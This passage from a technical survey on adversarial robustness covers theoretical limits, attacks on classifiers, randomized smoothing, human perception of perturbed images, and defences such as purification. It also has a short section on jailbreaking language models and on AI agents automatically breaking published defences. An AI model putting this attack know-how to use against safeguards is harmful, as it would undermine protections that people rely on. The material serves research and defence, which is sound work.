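With two equally common classes, hiding the classifier from the attacker does not lower the robustness limit. An attacker who knows only the data can still use the attack from the matching argument, which forces every classifier's error up to the limit.

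Keeping the classifier secret can, however, hide training shortfall. One classifier for the inputs on the line wrongly labelled the stretch between 2.4 and 2.6 blue, and its robust error at a budget of 0.6 was 40%. An attacker who knows only the data would move the inputs at 4 and 5 to 4.5 and leave the others alone, which causes an error of 10%. If the attacker can also query the classifier, ten random probes within reach of the input at 2 have an 84% chance of finding the faulty stretch. The number of queries then determines how much of the shortfall the attacker can exploit.

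With three classes, keeping the classifier's random choices secret can lower the limit itself. In the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a horse with no picture common to all three, the limit is one half if those choices stay secret and two thirds if the attacker knows them.

A weak defence can look far stronger than it is if the attacker doesn't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. Against an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression of each image and 39.6% with added random noise. Against attacks designed for each defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide, but the two ranges for JPEG compression, 28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%, do not overlap.

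An attacker who can't inspect a network can develop a change to the input on a substitute network, and the same change may also fool the hidden one, as in the smooth-generator model of Fawzi and colleagues.

### Attackers with limited computing power

The robustness limit doesn't account for how long an attack takes, but real attackers can only run searches that finish in a feasible time. Whether this constraint helps the defender depends on the data, and two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions.

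Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that restricting the attacker's computing power doesn't help much if the coordinates of an input are independent and the budget limits how many of them the attacker may change. Their attacker goes through the coordinates one at a time, and at each one estimates how likely the input is to be misclassified if the remaining coordinates are drawn at random.

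- If some value would raise this probability by at least a set amount, roughly 1/√n for n coordinates, the attacker uses that value.
- Otherwise, if the existing value lowers the probability, the attacker replaces it with one that does not.
- In all other cases the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

The attack needs no access to the classifier's internals. It only submits inputs and compares the answers with the true labels, and it runs in polynomial time. If the classifier's clean error is μ, the attack raises the error to a chosen level ρ and changes on average at most

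(2/μ) · √( n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) )

coordinates. An attacker with unlimited computing power also needs a number proportional to √n, so in this sense the efficient attacker does almost as well.

Because of its constants, the formula allows about 150 times as many changes as the earlier bound for unlimited attackers when the clean error is 1% and the target is 99%. With 3,072 coordinates, that is about 25,500 changes, more than there are coordinates, so the guarantee is trivial. It becomes meaningful only above roughly 212,000 coordinates. If the clean error is 10%, the guarantee for 3,072 coordinates is 2,550 changes. *Computational Concentration of Measure* later extended efficient attacks to much smaller clean errors.

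Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed problems in which limited computing power does stop the attacker. They start with any task and a classifier that small changes to the input can fool. They add a digital signature to each input, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. They also attach the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and otherwise answers as the old one did.

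An attacker who alters the original part of the input needs a new valid signature, and no fast algorithm can forge one. The error-correcting code ensures that replacing the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows would take more changes than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited time can try all possible signatures until one is valid. Since the signature is short, the forged input is still close to the original, so the new classifier is as vulnerable to this attacker as the old one.

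The construction assumes one-way functions that are extremely hard to invert. A rejected input also counts as a successful defence, although an attacker can trigger a rejection by changing a single bit of the signature. In a second construction, the classifier must answer every time, and its error is almost zero against fast attackers and about 50% against computationally unlimited ones.

Neither theorem shows that an unlimited attacker could defeat every possible classifier for these tasks. Garg and colleagues started from a task that is hard to learn robustly and proved a weaker version: every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn is vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but some classifier resists fast ones. They also proved that any such advantage over fast attackers requires computationally hard problems.

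The two papers' results are compatible. A signature depends on the rest of the input, so signed inputs do not have the independent coordinates that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume.

Neither result shows whether computational hardness can protect trained image networks, a question Garg and colleagues left open. The efficient attack works on any classifier, including a neural network, but it assumes that the parts of an input are independent, and the pixels of a photograph are not. The signature construction needs inputs that carry signatures, which the images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not. Hardness clearly doesn't protect the images for which PGD finds a harmful change in two or three steps. For the images that survive every known attack, nobody can usually tell whether no harmful change exists or one exists but is hard to find.

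### Attacker effort and language models

An attacker who writes to a language model usually has no perturbation budget, because any text is allowed. The attacker's strength then depends largely on effort, including the number of attempts, the computing time and the work of adapting to the defence. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers, and researchers often test defences against them with a fixed list of prompts or a weak search that ignores the defence. A good result on such a test may overstate the defence's robustness, as did the scores that Athalye and colleagues overturned.

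Language models can also do the attacker's work. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated and always needed careful tuning by hand. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by having AI agents try to break published defences against adversarial examples. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of those taken from real research code. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke about the same share of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%. Today's models are much more capable than either, so agents can probably break a larger share now.

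## Comparisons of norms, and tests against human judgement

In the Gaussian model, the robustness limit differed between norms, but each limit applied to an attacker restricted to one norm. If the attacker can choose the norm for each input, the limit can be far higher than for any single norm.

### Robustness to several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each weakly correlated with it. The table shows two classifiers in a made-up example. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of the 3,072 weak features has a mean of 0.054 or −0.054, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1.

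| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.108 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the strong feature | 5% error | 5% error | 100% error |
| the sum of the weak features | 0.13% error | 99.9% error | 0.15% error |

A good classifier exists for either attack alone, but no classifier withstands both. The ℓ∞ attacker can give the weak features of a positive input the values typical of a negative one. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of a negative input. The attacked inputs then follow the same distribution, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong for one class. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image.

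They then trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against several kinds of attack, using either every attacked version of each training image or only the most damaging one. These networks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single kind of attack. The worst result was on MNIST with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, where robust accuracy was about 50%. Training had hidden the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks follow, so the network looked robust until the researchers used attacks that need no gradients.

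An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the budget for each. Against a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp changes does no more damage than the stronger one alone, because the effect of the mixture is an average of the two separate effects. But combining ℓ∞ changes with a small rotation can do more damage than either alone.

It is unclear how much of the drop in robustness on real images comes from a higher limit. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can choose between an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can move an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. The estimated limit for the training images is still zero at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, so the conflict between these two norms on those images must come from training. The estimate doesn't show whether the same is true for an ℓ1 budget of 12, another common choice, because that budget allows ℓ2 changes of up to 3.46.

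Later training methods have recovered a few percentage points of robust accuracy. One of them, multi steepest descent (MSD), attacks each training image in steps, each in whichever norm raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized networks and raises the share of images classified correctly under all three kinds of ℓp attack from MSD's 15.21% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.84% to 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. *S2O* (2026) also reports record accuracy against all three norms together on CIFAR-10, for two sets of perturbation budgets.

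Union robustness scores need careful comparison, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, which can be much higher than the share of images that survive both attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) considers the gains from all these approaches still limited.

### Transfer between kinds of change

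Training against one kind of attack may also help against others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured this on 100 ImageNet classes with 32 attacks of five types. The types were ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, attacks that change the coefficients of JPEG compression, and "elastic" attacks that bend the image slightly.

Robustness to elastic changes transferred poorly. Training with larger elastic budgets raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did, but higher accuracy against the other four types. This held at every budget where ℓ∞ training was useful, so the result does not depend on how the two norms' budgets were matched.

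Many comparisons between norms do depend on how the attacks' budgets are matched. Kang and colleagues recommended a range of budgets for each attack. At the lowest budget, training against the attack should barely reduce clean accuracy. At the highest, the attack should either sharply reduce accuracy even after that training or confuse people. When they deliberately used mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

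*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks in several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. Networks trained for ℓ∞ were usually weakest against ℓ1 attacks. So an ℓ∞ score doesn't carry over to other norms, but the same caution applies here, because the size of the drop depends on the chosen ℓ1 budget.

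An ℓ1 attacker can make large changes to a few values, which an ℓ∞ budget forbids. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much these attacks rely on such large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%, and the attack spread over nearly three times as many values.

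Ordinary networks are thus fragile in so many directions that the attacker does not need to change any single value by much. In one CIFAR-100 case, changes of at most 2/255 per value were enough. With that limit, the attacker has to change at least 510 values to use up the ℓ1 budget of 4.

Adversarially trained networks varied more. For two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the strongest ℓ1 attack in the test lost more than 5% of its success under every cap the researchers tried, probably because these networks had learned to resist small changes spread over many values, so the attacker had to rely on large changes.

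The attack has to apply the cap throughout its search. When the researchers instead trimmed a finished attack to a cap of 16/255, one method succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 91.9% when the search applied the cap. Searches without a cap also sometimes missed successful changes. One attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, although every capped change was also allowed without the cap.

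### Why randomized smoothing loses ℓ∞ guarantees

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with guaranteed robustness. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the original classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. The answer then can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

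σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 1.16.

Dividing this distance by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, gives an ℓ∞ guarantee, because an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. The same ℓ2 guarantee of 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ change of 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 but less than 1/255 on ImageNet. Guaranteeing the standard ℓ∞ budgets at p = 99% would require a σ of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

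Another kind of noise can't avoid this growth. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible original classifier. They proved that its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. The argument has three steps:

1. If the attacker shifts the input by an allowed change v, the noisy copies must follow nearly the same distribution as before. Otherwise some original classifier could tell the two distributions apart and switch its answer.
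2. The noise must therefore be wide compared with v in the direction of v. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows changes of ℓ2 length ε√d in at least d/2 directions at right angles to one another.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared widths in these directions add up. The total is of order ε²d², or ε²d per pixel.

Gaussian noise already comes close to this minimum. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent in each pixel.

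Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allowed the noise to depend on the input as well. They proved that an accurate method that uses only the label frequencies can't guarantee an ℓ∞ radius larger than order 1/√d. Their accuracy condition, which they call mild, requires that any two inputs at ℓ∞ distance 1 remain distinguishable after noise is added. This includes two photographs that differ in a single pixel, which an image classifier doesn't need to tell apart.

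The noise need not drown out the useful information in an image if the extra pixels are redundant, although Blum and colleagues concluded that it eventually must. Copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, for example, multiplies the required σ by seven, but averaging each block divides the noise by seven again, so a classifier that averages first loses nothing.

These theorems limit only what smoothing can prove. A smoothing guarantee has to hold for every original classifier with the same label frequencies, including the most fragile one, so someone who can inspect the classifier may be able to prove more. For example, rounding still protects black-and-white images, however many pixels they have. Yang and colleagues themselves suggested collecting more information about the original classifier. One existing algorithm does this, but it is about 100 times slower.

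### A metric chosen after training

So far the defender has known the possible norms in advance. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) constructed a task that requires a much larger classifier if the attacker's metric becomes known only after training.

In a simplified version, each input consists of three copies of its class, 0 or 1, each encrypted with its own secret key. The metric sets how much changing each feature adds to the distance. The attacker can change only one of the three copies without exceeding the distance limit.

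- **If the defender knows the metric**, the classifier can store the key to one of the expensive copies and read the class from it.
- **If the defender doesn't know the metric but can store all three keys**, the classifier can decrypt all three copies and take a majority vote. The attacker can change only one, so the vote is always correct.
- **If the defender doesn't know the metric and can store only one key**, the attacker picks the metric that makes this key's copy cheap and replaces it with an encryption of the wrong class. The other two copies are unreadable to the classifier, so it gives the wrong answer.

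The full construction uses n features and makes each key very long, so that storing many keys takes a large model. With a known metric, a model of size ℓ is enough. A model of size nℓ is robust for every metric in the family. But if the attacker chooses the metric after training, an efficient attack fools every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2. With 10,000 features and an ℓ of 10¹⁰, that threshold is 5 × 10¹³, or 5,000 times the size that suffices for a known metric. (The paper's own worked example gives a lower threshold, 2.5 × 10¹².)

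The robustness limit is practically zero here, because the large model is robust in every metric in the family. In Tramèr and Boneh's problem, by contrast, a larger model would not help. The construction rules out a general method for making small classifiers robust in whatever metric turns out to matter. However, it relies on encryption, so it doesn't show that image classifiers face the same difficulty.

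### A forecast from scaling laws

For photographs, the changes that matter are those that leave the content recognizable to people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robust networks could become with more computing power, then examined whether changes within the standard CIFAR-10 budget leave images recognizable.

They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Quality was scored by FID, a measure that reaches zero when synthetic images match real ones in certain statistics, and the scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. In all, there were more than 230 training runs. The researchers then fitted formulas of the form

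loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the quality of the images.

According to the formulas, the previous record network was too large for the computing power spent on it. With the same computing power, a network less than a third the size reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier one. With more, the researchers reached 73.71%.

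The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The estimate extends the curve by a factor of four billion, since the largest run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the researchers' formula for compute. It also assumes better images than any generator in the study produced. Two versions of the fitted formula gave similar values of E, 0.48 and 0.52, but they have the same mathematical form for perfect images, so their agreement is weak support.

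The plateau also applies only to one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a lower E, so the forecast is not an estimate of the robustness limit. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that gaining robustness only by enlarging current networks and datasets takes a great deal of compute.

### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for a reason for the plateau. They asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They also had GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classify them.

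The people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images, and GPT-4 averaged 44%. If people got all the other 7,371 attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters recognized the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters and the network chose the same wrong class. Others showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

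The study shows convincingly that some images within the standard budget no longer fit their label, but the figure of 90% is uncertain. The participants were three colleagues who knew about the research, a small and unusual sample. The study also assumed, without testing, that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, and any mistakes there would lower the estimate. People misclassified more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before the attack, and such mistakes account for roughly three or four of the 9.5 percentage points of human error.

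The two figures of about 90% may also match by coincidence. The human figure comes from attacks on a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the plateau is for a hypothetical network with far more training. Attacks on that network would produce different images, and more of them might mislead people.

### Changes that alter the true class

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. But an experiment on MNIST shows that a classifier can still identify the original class when people no longer see it, so people's failures don't establish that perfect robustness is impossible.

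Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small changes to images of digits that make people see a different digit. Their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the same new label.

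| Change to the digit | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels changed (ℓ0), by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST. If changes within this budget can turn a fifth of the digits into other digits, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 80%. Yet the adversarially trained network in Ding and colleagues' experiments scored 95.1% at this budget. Part of its measured robustness therefore comes from ignoring changes that people consider meaningful.

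A network with a mathematical guarantee of 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 was a more extreme case. On the 100 digits altered by program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The guarantee is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which many of the altered digits no longer fit.

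A classifier can thus keep the original label for an altered image that people would label differently, as long as real images of the other class rarely look like it. MNIST digits are centred and upright, which leaves gaps between the classes that a network can exploit. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but it is a useful one in MNIST, and an ℓ∞ attacker can barely change it. The human errors on CIFAR-10 therefore show that a classifier might have to disagree with people to get its robust error below about 10%, but they don't prove that the limit is near 10%.

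Networks that resisted larger changes tended to match human judgement less often on the successful alterations. An ordinary network matched human judgement on 80% of the ℓ0 alterations, while the robust networks did so on 27% to 58%. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved the agreement, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

Very different changes to an image can have the same ℓp size. In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A budget of 19 would require a classifier to keep the same label under both changes, and a much smaller budget would allow the noise to change the label.

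### Small changes that mislead people

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". Researchers had mostly tested people with changes designed to fool ordinary networks, and these changes have little effect on people.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to ImageNet pictures. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

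The effect was much the same at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the result. But the budget was ten times the one used to train the network that generated the changes. An ℓ2 change of 30, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by about 20/255, while the standard ImageNet budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people fail at standard budgets.

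The changes also had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a comparable robust network. But the researchers designed the changes for a network, not for people, so the true human error at a budget of 30 could be higher, and smaller changes might be enough to mislead people. Human vision is therefore weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists, at least at large budgets.

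### Distances that match perception

One alternative to ℓp norms is a distance that reflects what people see. Learned distances such as LPIPS and DISTS compare two images through the internal features of a neural network, and they can rank changes very differently from an ℓp norm. Shirian and colleagues took an ℓ1 attack on an ImageNet network and capped the change to each value at 4/255. The attack kept 95% of its success, while the median LPIPS distance between original and attacked images fell by 68% and the DISTS distance fell by 62%. They cautioned that lower distances don't prove that people wouldn't notice the changes.

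A distance that matched human categories perfectly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label any new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example.

Imperfect distances can still be useful, but those computed by a neural network can be attacked too. An attacker can search for images that the network wrongly treats as close to the original, so the robust accuracy measured with such a distance depends on the errors of both the distance network and the classifier.

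### Text has no agreed distance

For images, an ℓp budget at least gives researchers a common test, so they can compare two defences at the same budget. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that fails on tiny pixel changes is not robust.

Text has no equally natural perturbation budget. Counting changed words, much as the ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, does not reliably measure how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while replacing most of its words with synonyms may preserve it.

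Jailbreaks have no original input from which to measure distance. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, whereas replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer changes too. Rando and colleagues therefore see no meaningful bound on the attacker, who may use role play, very long prompts or meaningless strings of characters. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. Without a bound, robustness cannot be plotted as a curve against the size of the attack.

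The definition of success is also less clear. Asking a model to repeat harmful text from the prompt may produce a forbidden answer, but it reveals no real weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be attacked itself. A model that refuses every request would pass all these tests but be useless, so tests of a defence also need to measure how helpful the model remains.

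## What a defender can change

The robustness limit applies to every classifier for the given data, labels and allowed changes. If a defender cleans, compresses or averages an input after the attack, that step is part of the classifier, so it can't push robust error below the limit. A defender can lower the limit only by changing the data, the labels or the attacker's options, or, with three or more classes, by letting the classifier answer at random. Other measures may reduce the training shortfall, or they may raise a network's score without making it harder to fool.

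### More information and fewer classes

A defender can choose what the classifier measures, but can't change what cats and stop signs look like. Adding a second source of information, such as a depth sensor next to a camera, can't raise the lowest error achievable under attack if the attacker gains no extra freedom to alter the first source, because the classifier can always ignore the new data.

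How much the new source helps depends on how far the attacker can shift it. In dataset B of the Gaussian model, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 erases all 200 weak features and leaves a limit of 50%. Suppose the defender adds one independent feature with a mean of 2 and the same noise as the others. By the Gaussian formula, the limit drops to 2.3% if the attacker can't change this feature and to 3.6% if the attacker can shift it by 0.2. If the attacker can shift it by 2, the limit stays at 50%.

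Merging classes can't raise the limit either, because merging the answers of any classifier for the original classes gives a classifier for the merged classes that makes no more errors. In the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a horse with no picture common to all three, a classifier with fixed answers had a robust error of at least two thirds. If "cat" and "dog" become "pet", a classifier that answers "pet" for every shared picture gets only the horse wrong, and the limit falls to one third.

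Merging classes makes the answers less informative, and merging all of them into one gives a perfectly robust but useless classifier. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the estimated limit is already zero at the standard budgets, so merging could help only by removing conflicts that don't appear in the sample or by making training easier.

### Refusing uncertain inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer. Zhang and Evans tested this with their label uncertainty scores, using a CIFAR-10 network trained for the standard ℓ∞ budget. They left out the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7. Clean accuracy on the remaining images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. No choice of 2% could have raised robust accuracy above 60.7%.

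The choice of images to refuse was therefore nearly ideal. The network classified only about 15% of the refused images robustly, compared with 59.5% of all test images. But the refusals removed only about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points of robust error, because ambiguous images account for little of that error.

Choosing which inputs to refuse would be harder in a deployed system. The scores came from people who had labelled the unaltered test images, but a deployed system receives only the altered input and has no annotators. Zhang and Evans also tried to identify mislabelled images from a network's predicted probabilities, but the result did not match the errors that people recognized.

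A refusal rule that looks at the altered input lets the attacker force refusals, as Shafahi and colleagues noted. In the example of ten inputs on a line, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move both the red input at 4 and the blue input at 5 to anywhere between 4.4 and 4.6. The best classifier without refusals gets one of the ten inputs wrong. A classifier that refuses to answer between 4.4 and 4.6 gets none wrong, but the attacker can force it to refuse the inputs at 4 and 5.

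Wherever an attacker can move two equally common inputs from different classes to the same point, refusing to classify that point replaces one forced error with two forced refusals. This helps only if a refusal is less than half as bad as an error. The definition of robust error used here counts a refusal as an error, so refusing can't lower the limit.

### Compressing the input

Shafahi and colleagues suggested that representing data in fewer dimensions could increase robustness, provided that doing so does not substantially increase the peak density U_c or reduce accuracy. A defender might reduce the dimensions with JPEG compression, coarser pixel values or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it.

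The first condition seems to be reversed. In the theorem for the cube, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images falls as U_c rises, so an increase would favour the defender. The danger is that reducing the dimension could also reduce U_c and cancel the benefit, as with the digits enlarged by copying pixels. A weaker guarantee of vulnerability also wouldn't prove that the limit had dropped.

The order of compression and attack matters more. If compression comes after the attack, the compressor and classifier together form a classifier of the original input, so the limit still applies. If compression comes first, the attacker perturbs different data, and the limit can move either way. For example, rounding CIFAR-10 values to 0 or 1 before the attack made Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained networks far more robust. Rounding afterwards would let the attacker flip any value that started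 within 8/255 of the midpoint. But compressing first can also reduce robustness. If a defender halves the width and height of an image made of 2×2 blocks of identical pixels, an ℓ2 attacker with the same budget can do as much damage as one with twice the budget on the large image.

Compressing images before an attack helps only against someone who alters the stored file. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign acts before the picture is taken, so the defender has no image to compress beforehand.

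Shafahi and colleagues called their second condition the stronger assumption, and it can fail badly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested a defence that cleans images for an AI agent. On questions about text in photographs, the defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 4.0 percentage points at full resolution. The defence's original version first shrinks each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, which increased the drop to 35.7 points.

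Compressing images after the attack can still make a robust classifier easier to obtain. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several compressors in front of an ordinary ImageNet network and attacked the whole system with full knowledge of the defence. Two of the compressors, MRIC and CRDR, are neural networks with a realism setting that controls how closely the rebuilt pictures resemble natural ones. At high realism, they replace detail lost in compression with plausible new detail, such as different leaf texture on a tree. The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

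| Compressor | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

JPEG provides almost no protection at 8/255 once the attacker accounts for it. The realistic compressors do better, and the researchers concluded that this was not because the compressors hide the gradient. One of their attacks followed the gradients of a second network trained to imitate the compressor, which should work if the compressor's own gradients are the obstacle. If the result holds, the realistic compressors reduce the training shortfall. But the attacks used only 10 steps by default, and the researchers presented better attacks on realistic compressors as an open challenge.

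### Removing the attacker's noise

Diffusion purification also does not change the limit. It is unclear how much of its high scores comes from getting closer to that limit and how much from being tested against weak attacks.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of denoising from that of randomness by attacking DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise for every image, 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with a single fixed pattern. They concluded that denoising provided most of the robustness. This now looks doubtful, because robust accuracy was only 16.8% in the later evaluation of diffusion purification with fixed noise. The two evaluations used different attacks, and the earlier one probably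 missed many adversarial examples.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 4.98% for another version of diffusion purification with its noise fixed, and 39.16% for that version after extra training. Its own purifier uses no random noise and kept between 48% and 69% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Raising one of the purifier's settings from 2 to 3 gave the higher figure but lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 85.7%. A 200-step attack still left 67.9%. These results are better evidence than a score that depends on random noise, but the attack used approximate gradients, and exact ones have lowered the scores of other purifiers. Even the purifier's best result, 69%, is below the 73.71% of the leading adversarially trained network.

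Comparisons between purifiers and adversarially trained networks are especially unreliable. *NADD* (2026) reports record robustness for a purifier on ImageNet under AutoAttack, higher than that of adversarially trained networks. But *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which also proposes a purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models because it could not follow their gradients. PGD works better against them if it averages over many draws of the noise. A purifier can therefore score higher than an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack without being more robust.

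### Randomizing the classifier

Many defences include random choices, on the theory that an attacker can't tailor an input to a classifier that keeps changing. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their random mixture of networks reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* later found that the robust accuracy of such a mixture falls sharply under a better attack.

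With two classes, randomizing the classifier can't lower the limit. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any randomized classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Suppose the classes are red and blue, and let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "blue" on input x.

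1. Drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1, and answering "blue" whenever h(x) exceeds it, gives the same probabilities.
2. On a red input, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes h as large as possible. That one change is the best attack against every threshold at once. The same holds for blue inputs, with h as small as possible.
3. The randomized classifier's robust error is therefore no lower than the average robust error of the classifiers with fixed thresholds. At least one of those does no worse than the average.

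This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, who assumed an attacker that pays a penalty for making changes.

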